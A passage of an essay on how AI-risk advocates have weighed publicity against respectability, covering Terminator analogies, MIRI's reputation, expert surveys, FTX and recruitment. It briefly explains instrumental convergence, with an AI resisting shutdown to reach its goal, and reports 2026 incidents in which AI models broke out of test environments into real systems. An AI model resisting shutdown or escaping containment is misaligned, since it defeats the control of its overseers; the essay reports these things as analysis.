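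Later guidance keeps the alarming conclusion but tries to make it sound less strange. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", avoiding hyperbole, and starting from real incidents such as deepfake fraud. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* also suggests beginning with concerns people already have, because there is "a fine line" between conveying the seriousness of the issue and sounding as though one has read too much science fiction. Campaigners who want mass attention evidently still worry about being associated with science fiction, but they see it as a reason to present the risk differently rather than to keep quiet.

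### The argument over Skynet

By the early 2020s, people working on AI risk routinely denied that their concerns resembled The Terminator. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on another podcast that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because listeners who thought of them would find the whole idea ridiculous.

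The anonymous blogger skluug (2022) objected to this habit in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, arguing that the film and the researchers share two premises: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skynet also acts to protect itself rather than out of hatred. A character in the first film explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the sequel it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. This resembles what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful. An AI with almost any goal, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off before achieving it.

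If that reading is right, people who complained that the film taught audiences to fear malice had misremembered it. skluug admitted that the time travel was absurd and that Skynet was not very clever, since humans fight it on fairly equal terms. In terms of cleverness, the real danger might be "worse than Terminator". The essay also argued for honesty about the resemblance. Someone who tells an audience that the risk is nothing like the film, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, will leave them confused or suspicious. The denial also does little good, since people find the plot silly largely because an AI wipes out humanity, which is what the researchers are warning about.

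The columnist Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper in 2021, took the blogger's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thought people disagreed because they remembered different parts of the films. Most viewers remember an android in a leather jacket shooting people, while he meant the nuclear war that Skynet starts off screen. He wrote that few people would read a book like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but a great many had seen the films. He was less sure that persuading a mass audience was important.

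The strongest replies concerned the audience. One commenter pointed out that busy people decide whether an idea deserves a good-faith discussion before they have one. Machine-learning engineers and technology policy specialists were already sceptical, their jobs rewarded practicality, and they might suspect that anyone who mentioned the film had got the worry from it. The commenter thought "not like Terminator" was usually the better answer for them. Another said that the film's silliness had been a serious obstacle in academia and policy. The essay's author accepted much of this, withdrew the suggestion that rejecting the comparison was fundamentally dishonest, and agreed that the effect depends on the audience.

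The commenters' distinction between experts and the public helps explain the early strategy. Before 2014, the Singularity Institute most wanted to reach mathematicians, AI researchers and donors. If the Terminator comparison attracts ordinary viewers but repels specialists, the institute had a reason to avoid it that a campaign aimed at voters would not have had. But nobody in the discussion had measured the difference, and one participant who often explained AI risk to others reported that the film usually made the danger feel more real to his listeners without making it less plausible. He found that most people could separate the time travel from the rest, particularly if he pointed out the differences straight away.

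A stronger version of the worry about misunderstanding was that, even if the films get Skynet's motives roughly right, they spend most of their time on physical fights that humans can win. A viewer might conclude that the danger lies in armed androids and that people could defeat them with courage and heavier weapons. Yglesias drew almost the opposite lesson. In the second film the heroine tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the company's research, and in the third we learn that she only delayed it. He inferred that sabotage and national bans would fail because rival countries would carry on, so somebody had to solve the technical problem of building a safe AI. Another viewer could take the same plot as a reason for an international ban, so the films do not seem to push people towards any one remedy.

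### What surveys and experiments found

In 2018, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published the nearest thing to a direct test, an experiment on whether science fiction affects American opinion about autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to scare people.

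Writing for the political science website Good Authority, Young and Carpenter described surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half of the sample answered the film questions after the ones about weapons, and the other half answered them first, so they had science fiction fresh in their minds.

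Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, they mostly gave moral and tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

This is some evidence against both worries. The film reminders did not make people laugh off the danger, and the label did not frighten them into opposing the weapons. But with about 500 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The result for devoted viewers comes from a small part of the sample, and people who choose to watch many robot films may differ from others in other ways. More importantly, autonomous weapons are far less strange than human extinction, so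 a person who takes armed drones seriously could still find Skynet ridiculous.

The survey also provides little evidence about officials and specialists. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote that he is "continually struck" by the influence of the Terminator films on the debate about autonomous weapons, and wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all without the films. His experience deserves some weight, but an insider cannot observe how the debate would have gone without them. Carpenter noted in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that researchers had rarely used observational data to study how popular culture affects global policy, so she interviewed leading campaigners.

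A more recent experiment tested messages about extinction itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 using 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages, so a typical person saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

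This is a bad result for anyone hoping to build a mass movement on the fear of extinction, but it does not show that people found the idea funny. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one could finish last even if everybody believed it. Losing a job is a more immediate problem than a machine takeover, and a person might reasonably prefer to sign a petition about jobs. The researchers, several of whom work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, offered explanations that mostly have little to do with ridicule. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate an unprecedented event to their own lives. They also blamed Hollywood for making AI takeover seem like a story about "superhero villains", but they tested no message that mentioned a film.

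Polls suggest that most people do not simply laugh at AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various surveys said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that held steady after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Expressing concern to a pollster takes no effort, however. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Other studies found that both experts and the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. The public seems to treat AI risk as a low priority rather than with contempt, and might have responded similarly to an early campaign.

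### After 2022

After ChatGPT was released, critics still made the same joke as in 2012, though it now applied to some of the people who had built the field. In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that part of the AI safety community consisted of "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that this was unsurprising, because there are few historical examples of a technology that might end the world, so experts and ordinary people alike use fictional ones. By the time he wrote, quite a few technology executives had called for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

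The headlines did not improve either. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites one from 2023 in which "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" would rise up "Like the Terminator", and says that strict AI bills followed soon afterwards. Nieman Lab also found that articles about extinction still ran with images from the films. Legislators took up the subject despite this coverage, so the film was probably never the main obstacle. By then, anyone with an internet connection could talk to a capable AI, and famous scientists had become frightened. The strategists had neither advantage in 2005, so a comparison with the Terminator may have harmed them more then than it would now.

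Some experts still call the danger fictional, including Barry O'Sullivan, a scientist at University College Cork, whose view the Irish Examiner reported in *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions* (2025). By then, though, advocates were looking for the kind of audience that the early researchers had avoided. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

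## Fear of a reputation as cranks

The early strategists worried about who explained AI risk to audiences, as well as about Terminator pictures, which could make the risk look silly whoever was explaining it. If audiences thought the best-known person warning about AI was a crank, they might decide that only cranks worried about AI and ignore the next person who raised the subject, even if that person was sensible.

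*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a Less Wrong post by a pure mathematics graduate student writing as "multifoliaterose", argued that an advocate increases existential risk by speaking if enough listeners disbelieve him. According to the post, listeners who hear him say something unbelievable, even if it is true, think less of him and, because they know what he campaigns for, somewhat less of his cause. They react more strongly if the claim looks like a bid for status. People who have never heard him then avoid the subject too, because they do not want to be associated with him.

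The student was thinking of Yudkowsky. Among the clever people the student had met in graduate school, most who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe his claims, and the student thought this had made them less willing to consider existential risk at all. The student suspected that donations to the Singularity Institute did more harm than good, and urged donors to withhold them until its staff were more careful about what they said.

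According to the student, two people at the institute disagreed. Michael Vassar, who then ran it, apparently thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use, though the student said this might be a misunderstanding and invited Vassar to correct it. Carl Shulman agreed that the institute had done the cause some harm, but thought the good outweighed it.

Their disagreement is easier to follow with symbols. Suppose an advocate wins over a fraction s of an audience and puts off a fraction r. Each convert adds v to the cause, and each person put off subtracts w. Speaking helps if

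s × v > r × w.

Vassar's reply amounts to setting w close to zero. Shulman accepted that w was positive but thought the left side was larger. An advocate who gains one supporter for every twenty people he repels does good overall only if gaining that supporter helps more than losing the twenty hurts. This is possible for a tiny organisation, since Thiel alone supplied at least a third of the institute's income. A commenter pointed out that a person who thinks you are mad gives you no less money than a person who has never heard of you. But losing some listeners does more harm, because a mathematician might have joined the research, and an official at a funding agency can turn down other people's projects as well as yours.

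The student relied on acquaintances rather than measurements, but these acquaintances were relevant because the institute particularly wanted to reach mathematicians. In February 2014 the student added a note to the post, saying that it had relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. The student wrote that the concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than the student believed, and that they did not apply to MIRI at that time. This withdrew the judgement of the organisation but did not change the general argument.

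### Why the label seemed to fit

Yudkowsky had no degree. When a reader of the student's post asked what his qualifications were supposed to be, another answered that he had spent a lot of time thinking and writing about the subject. That was a fair reply, since there was not yet an established field in which he could have qualified. But a stranger had no quick way to tell him from the many other self-taught people with theories about the future. His interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing, but considered it part of the charm.

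Yudkowsky also sounded grandiose about his own importance. He once explained that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety", while a colleague would have to recognise "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one turned up. The student complained that nobody had the information to check such claims, so people would take them as bids for status.

Readers of the post then argued about whether Less Wrong was a cult. One went through a checklist by Eileen Barker, a sociologist of religion, and concluded that the site probably qualified. Another applied the same checklist and found that two to four of its six criteria fitted, but that only one, single-minded pursuit of a goal, fitted strongly.

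They were arguing soon after a quarrel that summer. A Less Wrong user called Roko had suggested that a future superintelligent AI, even one built with good intentions, might torture people who had known it was possible and not helped to create it. He meant this as a reason to avoid building that kind of AI. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recounts that other users had promptly rejected the argument, and that Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. Yudkowsky said he had not believed the argument either, but was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea dangerous to its readers would publish it.

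One commenter called the episode an "extreme PR disaster", while another doubted that outsiders would ever hear of it. Four years later, a writer for *Slate* described Less Wrong users as "freaked out" by Roko's idea. Writers elsewhere claimed that Roko had been urging people to help build the AI, the opposite of what he meant. The ban lasted for several years, so users who could have corrected the story had little chance to do so on their own site. Probably the most damaging story about the group came from Yudkowsky's attempt to suppress a discussion, without any press campaign.

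The word "Singularity" also caused trouble because the public connected it with Kurzweil, the Summit's co-founder, whose forecasts of ever-faster progress many academics thought naive. Kurzweil had also founded Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for a two-month course. People confused the university with the institute, and some of the institute's supporters were embarrassed to say its full name. The Scientific American interviewer admitted that an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, in 2008, had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple.

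### Two sympathetic critics

Ben Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute and was still an adviser in October 2010, when he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The institute had also helped to pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008. He wrote the piece after people influenced by the institute filled the comments under a post about his work. They said they hoped he would fail, so that he would not kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

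Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the stronger claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity. He doubted that such a proof was feasible for any practical machine. He expected researchers to learn more by building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, and studying how they behaved. He had no objection to radical ideas and held several himself, but said that his did not involve "telling whole research fields that if they succeed they're bound to kill everybody".

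A more polite critic would have spared Goertzel the comparison with the Holocaust but would still have made the accusation, because it followed directly from what the institute believed. AGI researchers were also the people who most needed to hear it.

Karnofsky, a possible funder of the institute, asked in 2012 why it had not won more impressive endorsements if its claims were so important and its arguments so good. Supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak he thought both disagreed. He also saw no evidence, such as prizes or successful companies, for the staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. He suspected them of blaming other people's disbelief on poor reasoning when they should have been improving their own arguments. The student had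 attributed much the same attitude to Vassar.

Karnofsky's most original objection was technical. He expected AGI to work by default as a "tool", like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. He thought a tool would be much safer than an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and he found almost nothing about the distinction in the institute's publications. Companies have since built AI agents in large numbers, so he was too optimistic about how people would use the technology. The institute may have had the stronger argument, but Karnofsky judged it by its publications, which did not explain its position clearly.

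Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not answered in clear writing.

Karnofsky's conclusion fits the student's theory badly. He distrusted MIRI, yet he still considered preventing human extinction a fairly promising cause, and suggested that interested donors set money aside for better organisations. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he later helped to lead, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. However, the student's theory is about people who hear one odd remark and never come back, while Karnofsky had read most of what the institute published and talked at length with its supporters.

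### The nanotechnology precedent

Another group of futurists had already tried seeking fame first. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to molecular nanotechnology, the idea of tiny machines that could build almost anything by placing atoms precisely. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, his technical thesis appeared six years after the popular book. Scientists did not want the public to expect medical miracles they did not yet know how to deliver. They also did not want to be "blamed for building dangers they considered impossible", a complaint that many AI researchers would later have recognised.

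After leaving MIRI to work for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser studied the episode in its *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He compared nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of preserving dead people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In both fields, advocates sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighboring fields. Chemists and cryobiologists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money.

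The scientists then shut the newcomers out. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The American government's nanotechnology research programme, which Congress wrote into law in 2003, largely excluded Drexler and supported more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

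Muehlhauser said he was very uncertain whether the publicity had made much difference. Both fields might have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. If so, they are a poor guide to AI, where the machines were eventually built. Chemists would probably have forgiven Drexler for writing a popular book if somebody had built one of his assemblers in 2000.

In a counterexample from the same study, philosophers and theologians calling themselves bioethicists began taking over medical ethics from American doctors in the 1960s, which annoyed many of the doctors. The doctors had neglected the subject, and when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready to give it. By then they had respectable institutes, and philanthropists had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on the field. The doctors' resentment did not stop the bioethicists,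 because officials wanted their advice.

### Papers, allies and a new name

The Singularity Institute tried to become more like an ordinary research organisation and recruited advisers with good credentials. Bostrom was already on its advisory board when Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined in March 2010. Dai (2010) expressed surprise at the news in *everything-list and the Singularity*. Such advisers made the institute more respectable, but they did not always share its views. Goertzel listed Bostrom among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea.

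By the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute had published more than 30 research papers, and its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that research would get a much larger share of the money it raised. The institute had also sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name as part of the deal. Respectability was therefore not the only reason for the name change, but it influenced the choice of a new name. According to MIRI (2013), researchers said during its market research that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute settled on a name as general as those of university departments.

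In *MIRI strategy*, a discussion on Less Wrong later that year, one reader wanted MIRI to write a short, persuasive document and get as many people as possible to read it. Another replied that MIRI should keep courting elite academics. He thought Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook, had already supplied some "proof by authority" by taking the danger seriously. He said winning over more senior people would let younger researchers work on the problem "without ruining their careers", and that some doctoral students were pursuing it as a hobby while writing a thesis on something else.

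By his argument, credentials are useful because they protect the careers of people who are already interested. It is less clear whether the institute's own papers changed many minds. An AGI researcher in the same discussion said that most of his colleagues now accepted that a powerful AGI could be dangerous, and he credited Yudkowsky for this. But many of them still did not think disaster was likely, and the researcher was waiting for MIRI to publish a technical argument that it was.

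### What the experts thought

By 2016 the best-known advocate was Bostrom, an Oxford professor whose university's press had published his book. That September, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts regarded AI as a threat to humanity. He quoted an anonymous senior researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Etzioni's evidence was a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows in March 2016 when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied.

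| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that 92.5 per cent of these experts were not worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, objected that Etzioni had never asked about danger. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and Dafoe suggested that the same figures would support the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. They also pointed to a survey, cited by Bostrom, that did ask about danger. It went to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, but only 29 replied. More than half of those who answered saw at least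 a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison of Bostrom to Trump. Bostrom's position at Oxford had not protected him from the insult, but a researcher who had co-written the field's main textbook answered it in the same magazine. In 2010, Yudkowsky had no one of that standing to defend him.

Supporters had also been collecting famous names. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, answered a list of sceptics by listing full professors and respected industry scientists who had made strong statements about superintelligence. Such lists leave out researchers who are worried but would rather not say so publicly. A survey can reach some of these people, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that the median researcher gave AI a one-in-twenty chance of being extremely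 bad overall. Nearly half wanted the field to do more safety research, while 11 per cent thought it already had too high a priority.

Katja Grace, who had led that survey, and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, and the two surveys mostly reached different people because the field had grown enormously. Still, the typical estimate seems to have changed very little in seven years, even though researchers became much more willing to discuss the risk publicly.

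### The FTX collapse

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. By then, the movement supplied much of the money for AI safety. Bankman-Fried's charitable Future Fund had committed more than $100 million, with AI risk among its priorities. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned grantees that many payments would probably never arrive. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

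AI risk researchers lost their grants when FTX collapsed, and critics could associate them with a convicted criminal. FTX's bankruptcy managers also wanted to investigate $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Nobody has shown that an interview or newspaper article by the early strategists did comparable damage.

The harm from FTX was mostly financial, though. In May 2023, six months after the bankruptcy, that same organisation persuaded many of the most eminent people in AI to sign a public warning. If a discredited advocate damages a cause, a fraudulent patron should have deterred at least some of them. But ChatGPT came out within three weeks of the bankruptcy, so nobody can tell how much harm FTX would have done in a year when AI drew less attention.

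### When famous people joined in

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them, so that each worried expert would know the others were worried too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. By the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

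Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and argued that governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing data centres. If the student's theory were right, such an extreme demand in a mass-market magazine would have made respectable people avoid the subject. The signatories still put their names to the statement, though perhaps its mild wording helped them keep their distance from him.

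Advances in AI explain when the risk began to be taken seriously better than the long pursuit of respectability does. Eminent people had long pointed to the risk, including, as Dafoe and Russell note, Alan Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Academics mostly ignored Good's 1965 article despite his standing. Hinton, who was already highly credentialed, said in 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that recent systems had changed his mind.

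The earlier work probably made it easier for him and others to speak. By 2023 a newly alarmed scientist could cite Bostrom's book or Russell's without having to start with a million words of Yudkowsky's essays. But this benefit came from academic work, and it does not show that the strategists had to avoid the press while they waited.

Credentials also gave critics a new reason for suspicion. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes a backlash in which critics still used words like "hysteria" and "science fiction", but also asked how people whose livelihoods depended on AI, or on protecting the public from it, could be trusted not to exaggerate. A chief executive who says his product might end the world is hard to dismiss as an ignorant amateur, but he may be advertising how powerful the product is.

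That suspicion is harder to hold against somebody who resigns. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that he said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly supported some of what he said. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who previously worked at MIRI, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

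*AI #185*, a newsletter, called this a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves begin to express it because others have. This is close to the reverse of the student's theory, since each credible speaker makes the subject safer for the next. According to the newsletter, the cascade had begun before Coxon resigned, and he sped it up. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon and his colleagues could point to those incidents, whereas Yudkowsky could offer only an argument in 2010.

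## Fear of attracting the wrong recruits

Ridicule and a bad reputation drive people away, but Muehlhauser also worried that a direct appeal would attract the wrong people, because he thought MIRI had already tried one and been disappointed.

He explained this in *MIRI strategy*, answering the reader who wanted a short, persuasive document. The reader thought writing one should be MIRI's top priority because a convincing explanation could reach a million people, while a new piece of mathematics is only one theorem. About twenty minutes of conversation had been enough to persuade the reader.

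Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky had appealed to people directly about AI in the institute's early years. This brought in a few good people, but it selected for "interest in future technology", and the institute needed people who were "able to think". When Yudkowsky gave newcomers a basic argument, such as that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, most of their responses were "basically random". So he wrote the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. Readers could enjoy either without being interested in AI. In Muehlhauser's experience, the people who liked them were much more likely to do something useful when MIRI later told them about AI.

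He was describing a selection effect, in which a message influences who responds as well as how many. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people come across a message, and 100 of them could do useful work on AI safety. A magazine article about superintelligent machines attracts a tenth of each group, or 10 useful people and 990 others. A long series of essays on reasoning attracts 5 useful people and 10 others. The article attracts twice as many useful people, but somebody has to pick them out of a crowd of a thousand. The essays are the better choice only if the 980 extra unsuitable people do more harm than the 5 extra useful people do good.

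### The pamphlet figures

Muehlhauser guessed that a charity digging wells in Africa would have to hand out about 1,000 pamphlets to get five useful responses, and that MIRI would need about 100,000 because its ideas were too far from what most people already believed. The institute had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and "it accomplished nothing".

Yudkowsky had made a similar guess in *The Plan to Singularity*, based loosely on his experience with one of his websites. He thought at most one in 1,000 readers would be likely to help in the early stages. He expected readers already comfortable with very advanced technology to respond about ten times as often.

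| Guess | People reached for each useful recruit | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser: pamphlets about wells | 200 | 0.5% |
| Muehlhauser: pamphlets about AI risk | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Yudkowsky: ordinary readers | 1,000 or more | 0.1% or less |
| Yudkowsky: technology enthusiasts | about 100 | about 1% |

Nobody had measured any of these rates. Muehlhauser also counted pamphlets handed out, while Yudkowsky counted only people who had read the text. If one person in twenty reads a pamphlet that a stranger gives them, the two men's guesses about ordinary readers agree exactly. But they disagreed about people who already liked futuristic technology. Yudkowsky had hoped to do better by addressing them, and Muehlhauser later blamed the poor results on recruiting them.

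Pamphlets could still have been worthwhile at Muehlhauser's low figure of one useful recruit per 20,000 people. Reaching a million people would produce 50 recruits, several times MIRI's staff at the time. If each pamphlet cost 20 cents to print and distribute, a recruit would cost $4,000. Muehlhauser thought MIRI could find useful people more cheaply by giving the Harry Potter novel to leading universities and technology companies. He said there was already good evidence that this worked, but he did not give the evidence or a cost for either method.

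Other participants pressed him on the experiment with the pamphlet. One failure could not show that every pamphlet would fail, and the reader who started the discussion suggested testing drafts on small groups and revising them until they stopped improving. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's failure to convince many people in 2001 said little about what he could do in 2013, when he had changed many of his views. Somebody reminded Muehlhauser that a short paragraph by I. J. Good had convinced him. He answered that people who could be convinced that way existed but were rare.

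The two sides were partly counting different people. The reader had found that intelligent people could take AI risk seriously after less than an hour of conversation. When asked, the reader explained that taking it seriously meant starting to worry and agreeing to read more. Muehlhauser was counting people who would do something useful. A voter can support a law without being able to contribute to research, so the reader's standard would suit a political campaign much better than it suited MIRI.

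Muehlhauser was still making direct appeals, too. He had given a 25-minute talk about AI risk at Facebook and two smaller technology companies, though he did not yet know how much good it would do. Such companies have already partly selected the audience through hiring.

### What unsuitable recruits might do

Muehlhauser did not explain exactly how the wrong people would damage MIRI's work. They might waste the staff's time, lower the standard of argument, become bad spokespeople, or hurt somebody.

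Lost time would have been the most immediate problem. Somebody has to answer newcomers' emails, read their proposals and decide whom to trust. The institute paid only four full-time salaries in 2011, so a few hundred enthusiasts could easily have taken up much of its research time. A larger organisation can hire people to deal with them, so this worry should have faded as the field gained funding.

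Newcomers can also change a discussion without meaning to. If most participants have read the same long essays, somebody will usually notice when a comment repeats an old mistake, but if most have read only a news article, they may vote for it. This seems to have happened to some extent on Less Wrong after ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 the site's moderators said that many new users seemed to come for AI and not for the site's standards of argument, which was almost the same complaint Muehlhauser had made about the early 2000s. They became stricter about what new users could post. The problem was real, but moderation gave the site a way to deal with it without hiding from the public.

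A bad spokesperson is harder to moderate, because outsiders decide whom they listen to. The people who told Goertzel that he was committing a holocaust had no official position at the institute, but he still blamed its ideas for their behaviour. In 2010, such people were more likely to have come through the institute's own writing than from a mass audience.

A recruit drawn in by a mass-market magazine later caused a similar problem. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips appeared in which he said the "proper reaction" would be for people to go to the country's AI laboratories and "burn them down".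 Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

His case fits the fear fairly well, because a popular article attracted someone who was good at reaching ordinary people, and his words then embarrassed a respectable organisation. But the organisation chose him as a spokesperson, and it could have avoided that mistake by listening to more of his podcast first. Careless newcomers were also not the only people using alarming language, since Yudkowsky had brought up bombing data centres in his own article.

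### Effective altruists' theories of growth

Effective altruists developed more general versions of the argument. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) described people by their awareness of a movement (how much they know about it) and their inclination towards it (how favourably they feel about it, or would feel if they knew more). Publicity raises many people's awareness, while advocacy tries to make a smaller number more favourably inclined.

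He gave the example of a movement with 10,000 members that gains 10 a day and will eventually have a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people at once, which puts the movement a month ahead, but it permanently puts off 1 per cent of the people who might have joined. Gaining the remaining 990,000 members a month earlier adds 82,500 years of one person's work. Having 10,000 fewer members for twenty years after growth stops loses 200,000 years of work, more than twice as much as the stunt adds.

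The answer depends heavily on how long people hold a grudge. With the same numbers, the stunt does more good than harm if the damage lasts less than about eight years after the movement reaches full size. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that timing also matters, and recommended concentrating on awareness if work done soon is much more valuable than work done later. Somebody who expects AGI within ten years has little reason to protect the size of a movement in thirty years. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for patience, though the early strategists often believed in both.

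In this calculation, the harm comes from people who stay away, and every recruit is equally useful. Cotton-Barratt revised that assumption in a November 2017 foreword. He wrote that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and that some people can contribute far more than others. Ten people form 45 possible pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, which gives an idea of how quickly coordination becomes harder. He suggested that an ideal community might include as many as possible of the people best placed to help and few others, which for some problems could mean "quite a small community". Muehlhauser had said something similar about MIRI.

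For existential risk, Cotton-Barratt thought the main obstacle to attracting supporters was the lack of credible research. He advised doing research that showed people the problem could be worked on, even if other research would have had a bigger direct effect. On this view, quiet research could prepare for later publicity.

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped to organise the movement, distrusted the mass media. Fidelity means how much of an idea survives when one person passes it to another. A high-fidelity method, such as a long conversation, can convey many ideas, explain them in depth, reach people in a setting where they might change their minds, and show the speaker what the listener has misunderstood. A heated political argument on Twitter does none of this.

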